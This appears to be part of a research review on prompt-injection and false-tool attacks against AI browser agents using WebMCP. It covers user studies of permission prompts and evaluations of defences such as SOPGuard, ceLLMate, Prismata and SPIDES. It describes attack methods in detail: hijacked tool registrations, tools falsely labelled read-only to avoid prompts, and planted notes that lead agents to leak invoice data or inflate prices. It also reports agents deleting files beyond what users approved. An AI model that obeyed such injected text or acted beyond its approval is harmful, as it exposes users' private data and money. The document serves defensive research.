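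These figures rely on people's accounts of their own behaviour, so people may be less careful than they say. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) found less reported care in a smaller group. They questioned 16 people before a study of their permission system, ConLeash. Three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away.

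About three-quarters of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues looked more closely when a request involved writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges, and 63.6 per cent did so when a request was unexpected. Almost all were more willing to grant read-only access. These habits make sense when a request is described accurately, but tool framing can exploit them. A fake address check labelled read-only that seems to be part of the checkout looks harmless and expected, so even a fairly careful customer has little reason to examine it closely.

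*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of damage caused by agents misusing files. Missing or inadequate user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, which some people do to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the user had seen a prompt that did not give enough information. A few reports fell into both groups.

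A prompt can be accurate but uninformative. For example, a request to run a project's setup script names the script but doesn't show the code inside it, so the user approves whatever that code does. A prompt for a WebMCP tool has the same weakness.

The 290 reports can't show how often users approve harmful actions, because people rarely publish reports about sessions where nothing went wrong. The reports also leave out much of the damage that nobody noticed. The user was not the most common cause. Zhong and colleagues found that the model contributed to 168 cases and the software around it to 218.

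### Screens that help people decide

Giving people more information can make them much better at refusing harmful requests. Hossain and colleagues tested this with requests that look harmless unless the reviewer knows what happened earlier. In one example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hostile note in a supplier's document leads the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so a reviewer cannot spot the problem from the request alone.

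The study had 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each of four screens. Each person judged six harmful requests and six legitimate ones.

| Screen | What it showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | The tool's actual inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
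| Full log | The user's original instructions and every earlier step as well, in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Consequence screen | The same facts as the log, organised around what the action would do | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The consequence screen for the auditor's file showed that the agent had built the attachment from the full invoice records and was about to send it. The screen did not label this a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare the action with the user's instructions, shown on the same screen.

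Most of the improvement came from adding facts. People approved harmful requests 22.5 percentage points less often with the full log than with the plain prompt. Reorganising those facts lowered the approval rate by another 8.3 points. Hossain and colleagues designed the study mainly to test the effect of reorganising, but the evidence for it is uncertain. Their adjusted estimate is a reduction of 7.9 points, with a 95 per cent interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

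The consequence screen did no better than the log when a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with each screen. A single sentence may not be enough to explain how private data passed through several files.

People would probably approve more harmful requests in everyday use than the volunteers did. The volunteers were there to review requests, and half of the requests they saw were harmful, whereas a real customer sees few harmful requests and mainly wants to finish a purchase. More informative screens also take longer to review. At 33 seconds each, 18 prompts would take about ten minutes, but Yan's participants spent less than two and a half minutes on theirs.

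A consequence screen also needs a reliable record of what the agent has done, because it can't warn the user about a violation that goes undetected. The researchers supplied the facts in the user study, but a finished product would have to find them automatically. In a separate test, the monitoring software that Hossain and colleagues built for this purpose detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations.

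ConLeash tries to reduce the number of prompts without giving the agent unlimited access. When a user wants to approve an action permanently, it offers limits on that approval, such as letting the agent email only certain files to a certain person. The agent has to ask again to go beyond those limits.

Li, Khabra and colleagues had 16 participants complete three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary prompts. They chose a limited form of "Always Allow" in 46.3 per cent of their decisions with ConLeash, and an unlimited form in 13.3 per cent of their decisions with ordinary prompts. Fifteen of the 16 preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference.

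The study shows that people will use limits if software makes them easy to choose, but it does not report how often people approve harmful requests. Someone who chooses too wide a limit or approves the next prompt without reading it is still at risk. ConLeash also assumes that the tools are not malicious, so the results provide little evidence about a page with a false tool.

The 13.3 per cent figure looks low for a group in which 13 of 16 people said they used "Always Allow" to dismiss prompts. Participants may have been more careful because researchers were recording their choices. One permanent approval also prevents many later prompts, so people can rely heavily on the option without choosing it often.

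Software could also learn to answer permission requests for the user. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people what data an agent should share in different situations, and built a system that predicted their choices with 85.1 per cent accuracy. But participants often granted too much access or too little, and a system that learns from their choices may repeat those mistakes.

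Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired. They also recommend that software show whether an action can be undone and let users reject a whole approach instead of one action at a time. A customer who refuses to give an address to one suspicious tool presumably does not want the agent to try another tool for the same purpose.

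### Protection depends on two rates

A consent prompt stops a harmful call only if the call triggers the prompt and the user then refuses it.

Share of harmful calls stopped = share that trigger a prompt × share of those prompts that the user refuses

The table illustrates how the two rates combine. The refusal rates come from Anthropic's test and the study by Hossain and colleagues, but the numbers of calls that trigger a prompt are invented. Each entry is the number of harmful calls, out of 100, that the prompts would stop.

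| Calls that trigger a prompt | User refuses 14% (Anthropic's testers) | User refuses 45% (plain prompt) | User refuses 76% (consequence screen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 14 | 45 | 76 |
| 50 of 100 | 7 | 23 | 38 |
| 20 of 100 | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| 0 of 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only 20 of 100 harmful calls trigger a prompt, the best screen stops about as many calls as the worst screen would if all 100 triggered one. Better wording has little value if an attacker can keep the prompt from appearing. An attacker could do this by falsely labeling a tool as read-only if the agent relies on such labels to decide when to ask.

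Users can also turn off permission prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin in a mode that skips them. Li, Khabra and colleagues examined 50 real sessions from software developers and found 291 calls that went beyond what the user had approved, including one that deleted a folder in an unrelated project. When they replayed the sessions under an unlimited "Always Allow", none of these calls triggered a new prompt, while ConLeash flagged 278 of them.

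Claude Code's automatic reviewer stopped only 6 of the 291 calls, compared with the 89 per cent that Anthropic reports for dangerous commands. These figures are compatible because the reviewer looks mainly for actions that are dangerous in themselves, and many of the 291 calls were ordinary file operations that would have been safe elsewhere. A false tool on a shopping page could resemble those operations more than an obviously destructive command.

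The two rates are also linked, because asking more often can make people less careful. Suppose an agent asks about half of all harmful calls and its user refuses 17 per cent of those requests, the rate for early prompts in Anthropic's test. The prompts would stop 8.5 harmful calls in 100. If the agent began asking about every call and the refusal rate fell to 5 per cent, the test's rate after 50 prompts, the prompts would stop only 5 harmful calls in 100.

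### When nothing seems to be wrong

A framing attack may not trigger a prompt, and then the user has to notice the problem from the agent's behaviour or results. People are bad at this. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people completed everyday and professional tasks with agents that the researchers had manipulated. The researchers then asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

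Participants noticed 8.6 per cent of the attacks when they had only a general warning at the start. A reminder beside every answer raised this to 20.0 per cent, and an alert that interrupted the task raised it to 25.0 per cent. Fewer could explain what had happened, at 2.7 per cent with the general warning and 17.2 per cent with the alert.

The test software showed the alert when the agent's output was suspicious. Real products may lack this advantage, because a browser would first have to detect the attack. Some participants who missed the attack said the alerts had made them trust the system more, because they took the alerts as a sign that it was keeping them safe.

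Interruptions helped most when the result was easy to check. With the alert, half of the participants noticed an attack on a web search, compared with 9.8 per cent of those who saw only the general warning. In a travel task, the rate rose only from 7.9 to 15 per cent.

The travel task is the closest of the nine scenarios to tool framing, because the researchers altered a tool's description. The agent then inflated a competitor's price so that the user would choose the attacker's preferred company. The paper gives conflicting group sizes, but its results tables imply that about 20 people saw the alert in each scenario. If so, 15 per cent is only three people, which is too few to show that the alert helped. Participants could also see the false price, whereas a customer whose address leaks during an otherwise normal purchase may have nothing to check.

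In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of web pages designed to manipulate visitors, 22 participants completed eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent, completing eight others. They could pause a recording and either let the agent continue or reject what it was doing.

People generally avoided more of the tricks when overseeing the agent. For example, 80.0 per cent avoided a harmful preselected setting, compared with 33.3 per cent of those working alone. This was partly because Operator tended to stop and ask before sensitive steps. The groups for each trick were small, and oversight did not always help. Only 25.0 per cent avoided registering for an unnecessary account while overseeing the agent, compared with 40.0 per cent alone. Participants tended to follow the agent's chosen path and pay less attention to the rest of the page, where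 they might have seen a way to avoid registering.

Showing users more of the agent's work can also give them too much confidence. Hossain and colleagues cite *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), in which a new display helped people find an agent's errors faster but also made them more confident when they were wrong. A list of every tool an agent called might have the same effect if the false tool's name looked routine.

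In interviews and other preliminary work with 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users could later describe having paid less attention to an AI system but might not notice it at the time. The main experiment compares how 36 people oversee an agent when the agent's work is correct, contains a hidden flaw or visibly fails. A hidden flaw resembles a successful framing attack from the user's side, but the experiment does not study malicious tools on a web page.

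No user study of page-supplied tools appears to have followed the June WebMCP experiment by Lee and colleagues, so we don't know how many customers would notice an extra tool call if they received the right shoes.

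## Which protections do not depend on the user's approval?

Software can protect the user of a browser agent without relying on the user's approval. It can control who replaces a tool, what data a tool receives, which text the acting model reads, and where the browser sends requests. In tests, controls of this kind reduced successful attacks to zero or nearly zero. But they depend on identifying which scripts and text to trust, and an agent can't yet find out from the browser which script on a page supplied a tool. When their rules don't settle a case, several designs still leave the decision to the user.

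### Two trial defences against false tools

In their June study, Lee and colleagues tried a simple defence against each kind of attack. To prevent hijacking, their software recorded the origin of each tool at registration and rejected any later tool with the same name from a different origin. To prevent framing, it intercepted every call to a tool from an outside origin and limited which inputs the tool could receive. A false audit log might then record that the agent was about to send a report, but not what the report contained.

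With these defences, the average success rate of each of the five main attacks fell to zero, from between 36 and 100 per cent, although the agent still called the malicious tool in most attempts. Task completion was comparable to the baseline, but the paper doesn't say whether that baseline was a clean run or an undefended attack. The difference matters when an attacker hijacks a tool, because undefended agents then finished fewer than a fifth of their tasks.

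An agent can be misled without losing data, because the model makes its mistake when it chooses a tool, and the data leaves only when software runs that tool with the model's inputs. Software between these two steps can remove the data or refuse the call, and it works equally well however persuasive the tool's description is.

Limiting inputs is less effective against a tool that poses as the shop's checkout, because such a tool appears to need the customer's address and payment method. Withholding them would stop real purchases too, so preventing hijacking requires a defence at registration. Even if a false tool receives nothing of value, a misled agent may still believe the tool's output.

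The registration rule is incomplete as the paper describes it. In one hijacking attack, the false tool registers before the real one, so a rule that rejects later tools would keep the false one and reject the real one. The test software presumably knew which origin each name belonged to, but the paper does not explain how. Lee and colleagues also recommend that an agent recheck its plan whenever a tool changes and that software log every registration and call, but they built neither.

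### Ownership, trust labels and a second model

WebMCP-Phalanx, the August system from Lee and colleagues, adds protection in the browser and divides the agent's work between two models. When a script registers a tool, the browser gives that script a credential that other scripts cannot forge. A script must present the credential to withdraw or replace the tool. The credential is a capability of the kind Hardy proposed for the Tymshare compiler.

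All 20 attempts to withdraw or overwrite a legitimate tool succeeded without the credential check, and none of 20 succeeded with it. The result does not depend on how well a model resists persuasion, because no model takes part in the decision.

A credential shows only that a script registered a particular tool, not that the script is honest. If a dishonest script registers a false checkout tool before the shop registers its own, the credential protects the false tool from the shop. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the first script to register still gets the tool's name, so the credential does not stop the attack that succeeded in every run of their main June experiment. A script also loses its protection if it leaks the credential or offers a function that lets other scripts withdraw its tools.

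The browser then gives each tool a trust label. A green tool has a valid credential and has behaved as its author declared. A yellow tool also has a valid credential, but its author declares that it changes something. A red tool has no valid credential, or the browser has detected it doing something undeclared, such as sending data over the network despite a read-only label. The browser detects such a violation only after it has happened, so a red label can limit further damage but can't recover data already sent.

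The acting model, which can call tools, is paired with an inspecting model that can only read. The inspecting model checks tool descriptions and input schemas before the acting model uses them, and later checks what the tools return. Hostile text may still fool the inspecting model into passing it on, but it can't make that model buy anything or send data.

Lee and colleagues compared four levels of protection, with 80 runs for each entry in this table.

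| Protection | Successful attacks through descriptions | Successful attacks through returned text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 42 |
| Trust labels only | 71 | 38 |
| Software removes the text | 25 | 2 |
| A second model inspects the text | 0 | 2 |

Trust labels alone made almost no difference. Every script that registers a tool gets a valid credential, so the false tools looked as trustworthy as the real ones. The browser also issues labels before a tool returns any text, so they can't describe that text. Removing the text of tool results worked well, but removing the descriptions left 25 successful attacks because the model could still see the tools' names. When a second model inspected the descriptions instead, no attack succeeded, even with the most persuasive names.

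In the two attacks through returned text that got past inspection, the acting model called the attacker's data-sending tool because of its name, before the inspecting model had finished. Lee and colleagues suggest holding every call until inspection is complete. But the tool's description was clean and its result harmless, so waiting would help only if the inspecting model also recognised the name as misleading.

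The results also leave it unclear how much inspection the labels save. The design sends green tools straight to the acting model, and a compromised script's tool can qualify for green until the browser detects misbehavior. Yet the inspecting model stopped all 80 hostile descriptions, which suggests that it inspected tools regardless of label. A finished product might then have to inspect every tool on every page, and the paper gives no figures for the time or money this would take.

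An adaptive attacker who knew how the inspecting model worked defeated most of its description checks. As a last resort for red tools, the browser itself asks the user to confirm, but Lee and colleagues did not test this part of the design. Their results therefore do not depend on the user's judgement.

### Clearing a tool after the page changes

Clearing a tool leaves its earlier output in the model's input, so Lee and colleagues also ran their bank-transfer test with the full system. Each row of this table appears to be based on 20 runs.

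| Protection | Attack succeeded | Agent finished the user's task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 95% |
| Browser clears the tool | 70% | 80% |
| Browser clears the tool, and the full system withdraws trust from its output | 0% | 100% |

Clearing the tool prevented only two attacks in 20, which could easily be chance. The full system tracked which text had come from the tool and stopped trusting that text when the browser cleared the tool. This also removed the distraction that had kept some agents from making the user's real payment. The improvement over clearing alone is far too large to be chance.

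### Why an origin can't identify a compromised script

The two papers disagree about what a tool's origin can reveal. In a real browser, tools from a compromised script carry the site's own origin, so the June rule against same-name tools from another origin would never apply to them. The filter for outside tools would also treat them as the shop's own.

The June defences reached a rate of zero because the test software simulated a way to recognise outside scripts, which browsers don't do. The August results with labels alone show what happens when software can't recognise them.

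Page scripts can't reliably identify which script registered a tool either. JavaScript has ways to check which script is running, but another script on the same page can falsify the result. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend that the browser record which script registered each tool, and that the site declare which scripts it trusts. Sites already give browsers a similar declaration, the Content Security Policy, which lists the sources a page may load scripts from. The site has to decide which scripts to trust because it chose to load the advertising script, and loading a script for one purpose does not mean trusting it to supply a checkout tool. The declaration would not help if an intruder altered a script that the site had listed as trusted.

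In *What It Is, Not What It Says*, Iqbal (2026) recorded which script had created or changed each element on 1,270 real home pages. Ordinary origin labels attributed an average of 10 per cent of a page's elements to third parties, while the script records attributed 22.7 per cent. Of the third-party elements that could submit a form, origin labels wrongly assigned 92 per cent to the site itself.

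Iqbal's system, INTACT, uses these records to limit what an agent can do. When planning actions, it shows the model one element at a time, so hostile text in one element can't cause an action on another. To test it, Iqbal instructed a model to obey any hostile text it found. A planner that read the whole page followed the attack on 73.1 per cent of 1,091 pages, while INTACT's planner produced a step the attacker wanted on 12.8 per cent. INTACT requires the user's approval before acting on any third-party element, so the remaining attacks would still have needed it.

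For the ordinary tasks on the same pages, INTACT would not have prompted the user in 979 of 1,091 cases. But the restricted view made some plans worse. A judging model rated 10.0 per cent of INTACT's plans unsuitable for the task, compared with 4.9 per cent of the whole-page planner's.

The remaining prompts show why a site's own declaration would be useful. In 22 tasks, INTACT would have prompted the user about content from a server that belonged to the site but had a different domain name. For example, the holiday-rental site Vrbo loads content from travel-assets.com, and software can't tell from the addresses alone that the two belong together.

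Iqbal did not test page-supplied tools, and the study excludes attackers whose scripts can do the harm without the agent. INTACT also records with a script inside the page and assumes that other scripts don't interfere. Iqbal notes that building the recorder into the browser would remove the need for that assumption. This change would also bring INTACT close to what Lee and colleagues want for WebMCP.

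### Controlling data and actions across the browser

Other researchers have designed protections for browser agents in general, without page-supplied tools in mind. These limit what information can influence an action, where data can go, or which actions the agent can take for a given task.

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SOPGuard, which keeps sites apart by applying the same-origin policy to the agent. Wang, Chen and colleagues built it into BrowserOS, an open-source browser. SOPGuard labels everything the agent reads with the origin it came from, and the label stays with the data when the agent summarises or rewrites it. If the agent is about to write labelled data into a page from another origin, SOPGuard stops it and asks the user.

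Unprotected agents often moved private data between sites. With BrowserOS running on GPT-5.4, hand-written hostile text on imitation Reddit pages made the agent disclose private data from an earlier page in 3 to 42 per cent of runs, depending on the kind of site the data came from. On imitation Google Forms, the range was 81 to 100 per cent. SOPGuard made tasks take 2 to 6 per cent longer and stopped every transfer the user had not approved, but a real user might give that approval.

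SOPGuard also does not protect against harm within a single site. An agent that copied a customer's account details into a public review on the same shop's site would not trigger a warning.

*ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent click and type freely but checks each request the browser sends. Requests are easier to check than clicks, which can mean almost anything, because each request to a shop's server has a fixed purpose, such as viewing the basket or placing an order. The website publishes a list that matches requests to actions, and the site or a trusted third party writes rules for those actions. One rule might allow an order only if the total is under 50 dollars. An agent could still place two 49-dollar orders under that rule, so ceLLMate can also count orders.

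Before the agent starts, a model chooses the rules that fit the user's task, and the user confirms them. That model receives only the task and the available rules, so hostile text on a page can't influence the choice. In tests on 209 tasks, three leading models chose the right rules in at least 94 per cent of cases within each category of website. One mistake was confusing a wish list with a shopping basket. The confirmed rules stay fixed until the user changes them.

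Meng and colleagues tested ceLLMate's enforcement with 12 scripts that behaved like a fully compromised agent on GitLab, a site for sharing code. The scripts tried actions such as deleting projects and creating access keys, while the rules allowed only reading and writing issues. ceLLMate blocked all 12 and slowed page navigation by 7 to 15 per cent. But all these attacks needed forbidden actions. ceLLMate could not have stopped an agent from posting private data in a comment, because the task required permission to comment.

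**Inferring what a task needs.** In *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026), models decide which parts of a page the task needs, and ordinary code then removes or disables the rest. The system requires no list or labels from the website and does not ask the user. Because the models might themselves read hostile text, the design limits what they see.

Every button sits inside nested containers, which form a path from the top of the page to the button. A model judges each button using only the user's task, that path and the button's own text. If a product review tells the agent to change the user's password, the model judging the account-settings button isn't given the review. Another check works down the page and stops at signs that outside text is about to begin, such as a "Reviews" heading. It treats everything under the heading as untrusted, and a label further down can't restore trust. When the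 two checks disagree, the button gets the more restrictive result.

Prismata works because untrusted content on websites rarely contains anything an agent could click or fill in. In a sample of 90,408 pieces of such content, only 1.2 per cent did, and all but 94 of those had a warning sign above them. Hostile pop-ups succeeded 85.5 per cent of the time without Prismata and 0.7 per cent with it. When there was no attack, Prismata reduced task completion from 29.9 to 26.6 per cent, a loss of about one in nine of the tasks the agent could otherwise do. The extra model calls also raised the cost of 20 tasks from $1.11 to $1.62 in Villa and Tan's simulation, even when the software reused earlier decisions.

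**Tracking information flow.** SPIDES (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts what it can influence and where it can go. The user lists the sites whose owners they trust. Those owners label each part of their pages as trusted or untrusted, and state which sites may receive any private data it contains. The system then works in four steps.

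1. The software replaces untrusted or private text with a numbered placeholder. On a shop's page, for example, the agent might see the product's price but only a placeholder for the latest review.
2. The agent can send a placeholder to a separate model that has no tools. The answer comes back as another placeholder, so the acting model still doesn't see the text.
3. The agent can also reveal the text, but the software then treats everything the agent does afterwards as influenced by it.
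4. Before each action, the software applies a fixed rule. On a trusted site, the agent can click or submit a form only if no untrusted text has influenced it. To type without submitting, or to act on an untrusted site, it needs either freedom from untrusted influence or permission for that site to receive all the data involved. If an action breaks the rule, the software asks the user.

Zverev and colleagues tested five leading models on 28 imitation websites, with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed that whenever a model read untrusted text, the attacker could choose the model's answer. SPIDES blocked every attack, while 53 to 73 per cent succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model. These are worst-case figures, not estimates of how often real attacks would work. With SPIDES, agents completed 67 to 86 per cent of the ordinary tasks. With two of the five models, they completed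 more tasks than unprotected agents did, partly because SPIDES hid credentials and phishing messages that had caused some unnecessary refusals.

The perfect result depends on the user. SPIDES prompted for approval an average of 1.84 times per completed task, and Zverev and colleagues assumed an ideal user who always recognises an unsafe request. Real people often approve unsafe requests, so some attacks would probably succeed in practice. Without the user's help, SPIDES guarantees only that a prompt will appear before untrusted text can lead to a purchase or similar action on a trusted site.

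One version of a related design blocked every attack without asking the user. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026), the website's owner marks untrusted text, and the software hides it from the acting model. A separate model reads the hidden text and returns limited answers, such as a number. In tests by Zverev and colleagues, 4.6 to 6.8 per cent of attacks still succeeded because an attacker could supply false data that changed what the agent did. An extended version that also kept free-text answers hidden blocked every attack, but it completed fewer tasks than SPIDES with every model.

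The table compares these designs.

| Design | What it guarantees if its assumptions hold | Cost to usefulness | What websites must supply | When it asks the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOPGuard | Data doesn't cross between sites without approval | Tasks take 2–6% longer | Nothing | Before writing data into another site |
| ceLLMate | The browser sends no request that the rules forbid | Pages load 7–15% more slowly | A list of actions, and usually the rules | Once, before the task |
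| Prismata | The agent can't use parts of the page outside the task, apart from rare labelling errors | Completion falls from 29.9% to 26.6% | Nothing | Never |
| SPIDES | Untrusted text can't cause an important action without approval | Completes 67–86% of tasks, with 1.84 approvals each | Labels on parts of each page | When an action breaks its rules |
| Extended masking | The acting model never sees text marked as untrusted | Completes fewer tasks than SPIDES | Labels on untrusted text | Never |

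### Who supplies the labels?

The strictest designs need the most help from websites. Zverev and colleagues compare their labels to the accessibility information that many sites already provide, and argue that adding them would take modest work. But their test sites were fully and correctly labelled. SPIDES treats any unlabelled part of a trusted site as trustworthy, so a shop that forgot to label its reviews would expose the agent to any attacks in them.

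An agent's maker could write the labels instead. *Secure-CUA* (2026) uses hand-written rules to identify untrusted text in each application, but its rule list for GitLab alone has 66 entries. Writing rules by hand might be practical for a company whose agents use a few known services, but hardly for an agent that visits any site the user chooses. Prismata avoids this work by having models infer the labels, though the models sometimes make mistakes.

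Iqbal reports that a single wrongly labelled element raised the attack success rate against Untrusted Content Masking from zero to 6 per cent, close to the 8 per cent for a defence that relied only on instructions to the model. Iqbal also argues that site owners can't label everything, because third-party scripts add content while the page is running.

### What these designs would do about a false tool

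None of these evaluations included WebMCP tools. If the shoe shop's advertising script added a false address check, SOPGuard's rules suggest that it could catch the agent passing a bank balance to the tool, because the balance came from another site. It would not catch an address that the agent had read on the shop's own page, because the false tool shares the shop's origin.

Unlike Hossen's check at the service, ceLLMate might stop the address from leaving, because it checks the requests that the page sends as well as those the agent causes directly. The shop would not normally allow requests to the attacker's server. But shops often have to allow their advertising company's servers, and an intruder who controlled one of those could receive the address.

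Prismata and SPIDES exclude this attacker from their guarantees. Villa and Tan assume that a site has kept hostile scripts out of its own pages. Zverev and colleagues note that an attack on a site's software suppliers would undermine the labels, because a script that can rewrite the page can mark its own text as trusted. Both papers leave this problem to existing web defences. Assuming that a site's pages are free of hostile scripts is reasonable when the threat is a hostile review or a confined advertisement, but it excludes the attacker in both WebMCP studies.

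### Chrome's layered advice

Chrome for Developers recommends that makers of WebMCP agents combine fixed rules with checks by models, because no model can guarantee security by itself. Agent makers could adopt much of this advice now, because it doesn't require cooperation from websites. The guidance includes no success rates for these measures.

One fixed rule is that an agent should reject any tool result above a set length, since a long text gives an attacker more room and can push other information out of the model's input. This limit applies only to what tools return, so it would not cover the 1,203-word description in the June tests. Another rule is that the agent should deal only with origins that the task requires. This makes it harder for a hostile page to send the agent to the user's bank, but it does not block a compromised script on the shop's page, because the task requires that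 page's origin.

The guidance also lists the label for untrusted content among its fixed measures. The label is less reliable than a length limit because it works only if the website applies it and the model acts on it.

A technique called spotlighting helps the model tell untrusted text from instructions. The software can put markers around the text, which adds little length, but an attacker who guesses the closing marker can write it into the text and make the rest look trusted. The software can instead convert the text into Base64, a code that uses only a small set of ordinary characters. An attacker can't fake a marker inside the code, but the text takes up about a third more space. The model still has to decode and understand the text, so a plausible lie about the checkout procedure could still mislead it.

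Chrome for Developers also suggests classifiers, which are models trained to recognise hostile instructions. A classifier should scan the page and all tool descriptions before the agent runs any tool, then scan each result and return an error if it finds an attack. WebMCP-Phalanx runs its checks at almost the same points. Scanning everything before the first call would narrow the timing gap that let two attacks through in August, but the classifier would still be vulnerable to an adaptive attacker.

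Like the model that chooses ceLLMate's rules, the critic that Chrome suggests for reviewing planned calls usually doesn't read untrusted text. But ceLLMate's model chooses from rules that a trusted party wrote, whereas the critic judges a call partly by the tool's name, which an attacker can choose. Nobody has published a test of whether a critic would resist a misleading name better than the acting model does.
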